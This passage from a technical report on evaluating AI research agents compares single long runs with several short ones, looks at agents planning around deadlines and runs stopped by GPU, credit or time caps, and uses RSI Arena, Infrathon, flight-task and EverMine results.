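Hu and colleagues tested such a division with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six Infrathon tasks. The tasks included one training task and one inference task at each of three levels: single operations, components and whole systems. On each task, each model made one run with the full budget of 12 or 24 hours, two runs with half of it and four runs with a quarter. The full-length runs came from the main experiment, and the other 72 runs took another 2,592 GPU-hours.

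The best of four short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's score on single operations, 96.9% on components and 77.3% on whole systems. These are geometric means over two tasks and two models. The long run scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all four on whole systems. This fits the main experiment, where runs on whole systems took longest to approach their final scores. A quarter of the time is too short for many such runs, and running four of them doesn't make up for the lost time.

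On all six tasks, Astra did better with one long run than with short runs. Claude did better with short runs on both single-operation tasks and one component task. Allowing restarts in a benchmark made up of tasks like those three would improve Claude's standing relative to Astra.

Each model had only one long run per task, so an unlucky long run could have made the short runs look better than they are, or a lucky one could have hidden their advantage. The 77.3% on whole systems is well below 100%, and the long run won every time, but there were only four comparisons. The 102.6% on single operations is too close to 100% to show that either method is better.

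The budget unit also affects how this experiment looks on a chart. Each run on the memory task described earlier reserves eight GPUs. For both models, the best score from the two 12-hour runs was higher than the long run's score at hour 12. Claude's long run passed its short runs' best score at 12.67 hours, and Astra's did so at 13.90 hours.

On a time axis, the pair of short runs led for the first half of the day, but by then it had used all 192 of its GPU-hours, while the long run had used 96. Claude's long run passed the pair's final score after about 101 GPU-hours and Astra's after about 111, in both cases a little over half the pair's budget.

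### Serial and parallel spending outside AI research

Spending is serial when one long run builds on its own results, and parallel when several independent runs share the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on the five benchmarks described earlier. They divided a fixed number of tokens among one, two, five or ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. These are the average scores of six models at the largest budget:

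| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

Ten runs helped most on the first two benchmarks, where the model only has to give an answer. On the other three, the model works in a computing environment that keeps its files between steps, and ten runs pulled ahead only near the largest budget. Splitting 2 million tokens across ten runs on SWE-Bench Pro would leave 200,000 for each, which is apparently too few to do the work. Research agents also build on files and earlier results, so their tasks are probably more like these three.

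The table overstates the benefit of parallel spending, because a model gets credit if any of its ten answers is correct, and a user would still have to find that answer. Automated tests can often identify the correct answer for code, but a similar check is rarely available for medical advice.

Parallel runs helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long run. That test is small, and six models are too few to establish a trend. If the trend is real, comparing model generations using many short runs will understate progress, because older models gain more from the extra attempts.

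### Agents that plan around a deadline

Cutting a long run short also ignores that an agent may plan around its deadline. Let *S*(*b*; *B*) be the average score after *b* hours when the agent expects to have *B* hours. A curve read along 24-hour runs shows *S*(*b*; 24), and a curve from separate runs at each budget shows *S*(*b*; *b*). The two curves match only if, at every *b*, the agent's average score is the same whether it expects *b* hours or 24.

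METR gives the example of a person who would work differently with a day than with a week. Similarly, an agent with 24 hours might spend the first five building a fast test and then use it to try hundreds of changes, so it would have no result at hour four. With a four-hour deadline, the same agent would skip the test and try a few obvious changes. If it plans well, *S*(4; 4) is at least as high as *S*(4; 24), so using the hour-four score from a 24-hour run can underestimate what the agent can do with four hours.

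The same problem affects the other methods of matching. An agent that plans for one hour and is then prompted to continue up to 24 hours may already have chosen a simple approach that leaves little room for improvement. It might have scored higher if it had known the full budget from the start. An agent that knows it is one of sixteen attempts, of which only the best will count, should take more risks than an agent with only one attempt. METR therefore recommends telling agents and people both their budget and the scoring rule.

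METR considers it uncertain how much this matters in practice. Brilliantov and colleagues found a significant effect with one agent. In the two comparisons of serial and parallel spending, Hu and colleagues started separate runs with shorter budgets, whereas McFadyen and colleagues reused the early parts of runs with larger budgets. If agents pace themselves, reusing the early parts makes the short runs look worse than they would with a real short limit.

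METR also distinguishes a fixed budget for each task from an average budget that an agent can divide among tasks. An agent with 24 hours for each of ten tasks gains nothing by finishing an easy one in an hour, but if it has 240 hours for all ten, it can spend the remaining 23 hours on a harder task. Stopping early is then useful if the agent can tell which tasks still have room for improvement.

### Several caps at once

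Which cap is binding depends on the agent's burn rates. If the cap on resource *i* is *L*ᵢ and the agent uses that resource at a steady rate of *r*ᵢ per hour, the run can last at most

*T* = min over *i* of *L*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ

Agents with the same caps can therefore face different limits. The table shows six of the ten agents in RSI Arena. The ratings come from blind comparisons in which people chose between two assistants' answers. They are adjusted for length and formatting, and the average is 1,000. Progress is how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant the agent closed, as a median over 12 benchmarks.

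| Agent | GPU-hours (cap 1,000) | Credit (cap $300) | Ended by | Progress | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | $288 | agent | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | $299 | credit cap | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | $16 | agent | 57% | 1,002 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | $7 | agent | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | $127 | deadline | 45% | 938 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | $116 | agent | 41% | 887 |

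Grok ran out of credit after 102 hours. At its average rate, it would have needed about 337 hours to use its GPU allowance, so a larger GPU allowance would not have helped. Muse Spark had used all its GPU-hours by the deadline, but would have needed about 340 hours to spend its credit. Doubling the credit could have improved Grok's result, but probably not Muse Spark's. A chart that placed both agents at 1,000 GPU-hours would show Grok at a budget it could not have used.

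The time cap also differed between agents in practice, and equal caps on GPU-hours did not give them equal access to GPUs. MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Step 5 Preview joined at hours 48 and 53 with the full GPU allowance, but had only 96 and 91 hours left, respectively. Each agent could hold eight ordinary GPUs and eight more that the scheduler could take back. Eight GPUs supply 728 GPU-hours in 91 hours, so Step 5 Preview could have reached 1,000 GPU-hours only by also using GPUs that the scheduler could take back. The ten agents also shared a cluster of 64 GPUs, and one of Kimi K3's jobs waited almost 31 hours in the queue.

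TasteVal avoids most of this difficulty because its second cap, on elapsed time, rarely stops a run. When different caps stop different agents, an evaluator should publish what ended each run and how much of each cap the agent had used.

### More spending and better scores

Among the ten agents in RSI Arena, agents that used more GPU-hours did not do better. The rank correlation was −0.21 between GPU-hours and rating, and −0.01 between GPU-hours and benchmark progress. With credit used instead of GPU-hours, the correlations were about +0.32 and +0.24. With only ten agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so all four figures are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one.

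On the flight task, by contrast, runs that used more of their budget scored higher. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each run 18,000 CPU-seconds (a CPU-second is one processor core working for one second). Within pairings of harness and model, the rank correlation between CPU use and score was +0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.63. The correlation was positive in all six pairings.

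Both results can be true because they compare different things. Suppose a strong agent makes three runs that use 100, 200 and 300 GPU-hours and score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. A weak agent's three runs use 700, 800 and 900 GPU-hours and score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Each agent scores higher on the runs that use more GPU-hours. But the weak agent uses four times as many GPU-hours as the strong one on average and scores 0.20 lower, because it is worse at the task.

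This may not be the whole explanation. In an earlier part of the flight study, which covered many more pairings with three runs each, the correlation over all 103 runs was also positive, at +0.59. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including run length and the resource they measured.

Neither correlation shows what would happen if an evaluator changed the budget. In RSI Arena, the agents differ in skill, price and working habits, and each made only one first-stage run. Comparing runs of the same pairing removes the differences in skill, but the agent still decides how much CPU time to use. An agent may continue because its search is going well, in which case success causes the higher CPU use.

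On the flight task, all 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their CPU budget still made the full 40 experiments they were allowed, using methods that needed less computation. The cap on the number of experiments was therefore what limited these runs. The caps on the number and length of experiments would by themselves have kept most runs within the CPU budget. Each experiment could last at most two minutes on four cores, so 40 experiments could use at most 19,200 CPU-seconds, and only runs that kept all four cores busy almost the whole time would come near the budget of 18,000.

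Extra CPU time may have helped these agents by allowing methods that need more computation, or the agents may have turned to such methods when they already had a promising approach. To find out which, an evaluator would have to run the same agent many times under different CPU caps and compare the average scores. Infrathon's experiment with full, half and quarter budgets uses this design, but with very few runs.

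### A joint budget without exchange rates

An evaluator can also cap many resources without converting them into a single unit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EverMine*, did this for agents that look for patterns in cryptocurrency prices, which is financial research and not AI research. New work stops when a run reaches any of seven limits:

| Resource | Limit for a full run | Limit for a continuation |
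|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $10 | $3 |
| Submissions | 1,000 | 300 |
| CPU core-hours | 16 | 4.8 |
| Output tokens | 10 million | 3 million |
| Model responses | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Data written | 100 GiB | 30 GiB |
| Active hours | 48 | 14.4 |

The study compares agents with a fixed set of skills and tools to agents that can also write and revise their own. Writing and rereading notes takes tokens and time, which a cap on submissions alone would not count. The joint budget does count them, so this work leaves less for research. Over 18 full runs, the agents that developed their own skills had no consistent advantage. The largest difference in favour of either version was well within the range expected by chance.

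The continuations start from the middle of an earlier run, and each of their limits is 30% of the full one. The same scaling could provide the horizontal axis of a score-at-budget curve. An evaluator would multiply every limit by the same factor, for example 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and plot the average score against that factor, without needing any prices. A single run's position on this axis could be the largest share of any limit that it has used so far. A run that has spent $4, made 300 submissions and worked for 24 hours would be at 0.5, because it has used half of its time limit and a smaller share of each other limit.

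The choice of limits still affects the ranking, just as prices do. Suppose one agent needs $12 and 5 core-hours to reach a certain score, and another needs $8 and 15 core-hours. Only the second agent reaches that score within EverMine's limits of $10 and 16 core-hours, but only the first would with limits of $15 and 10 core-hours.
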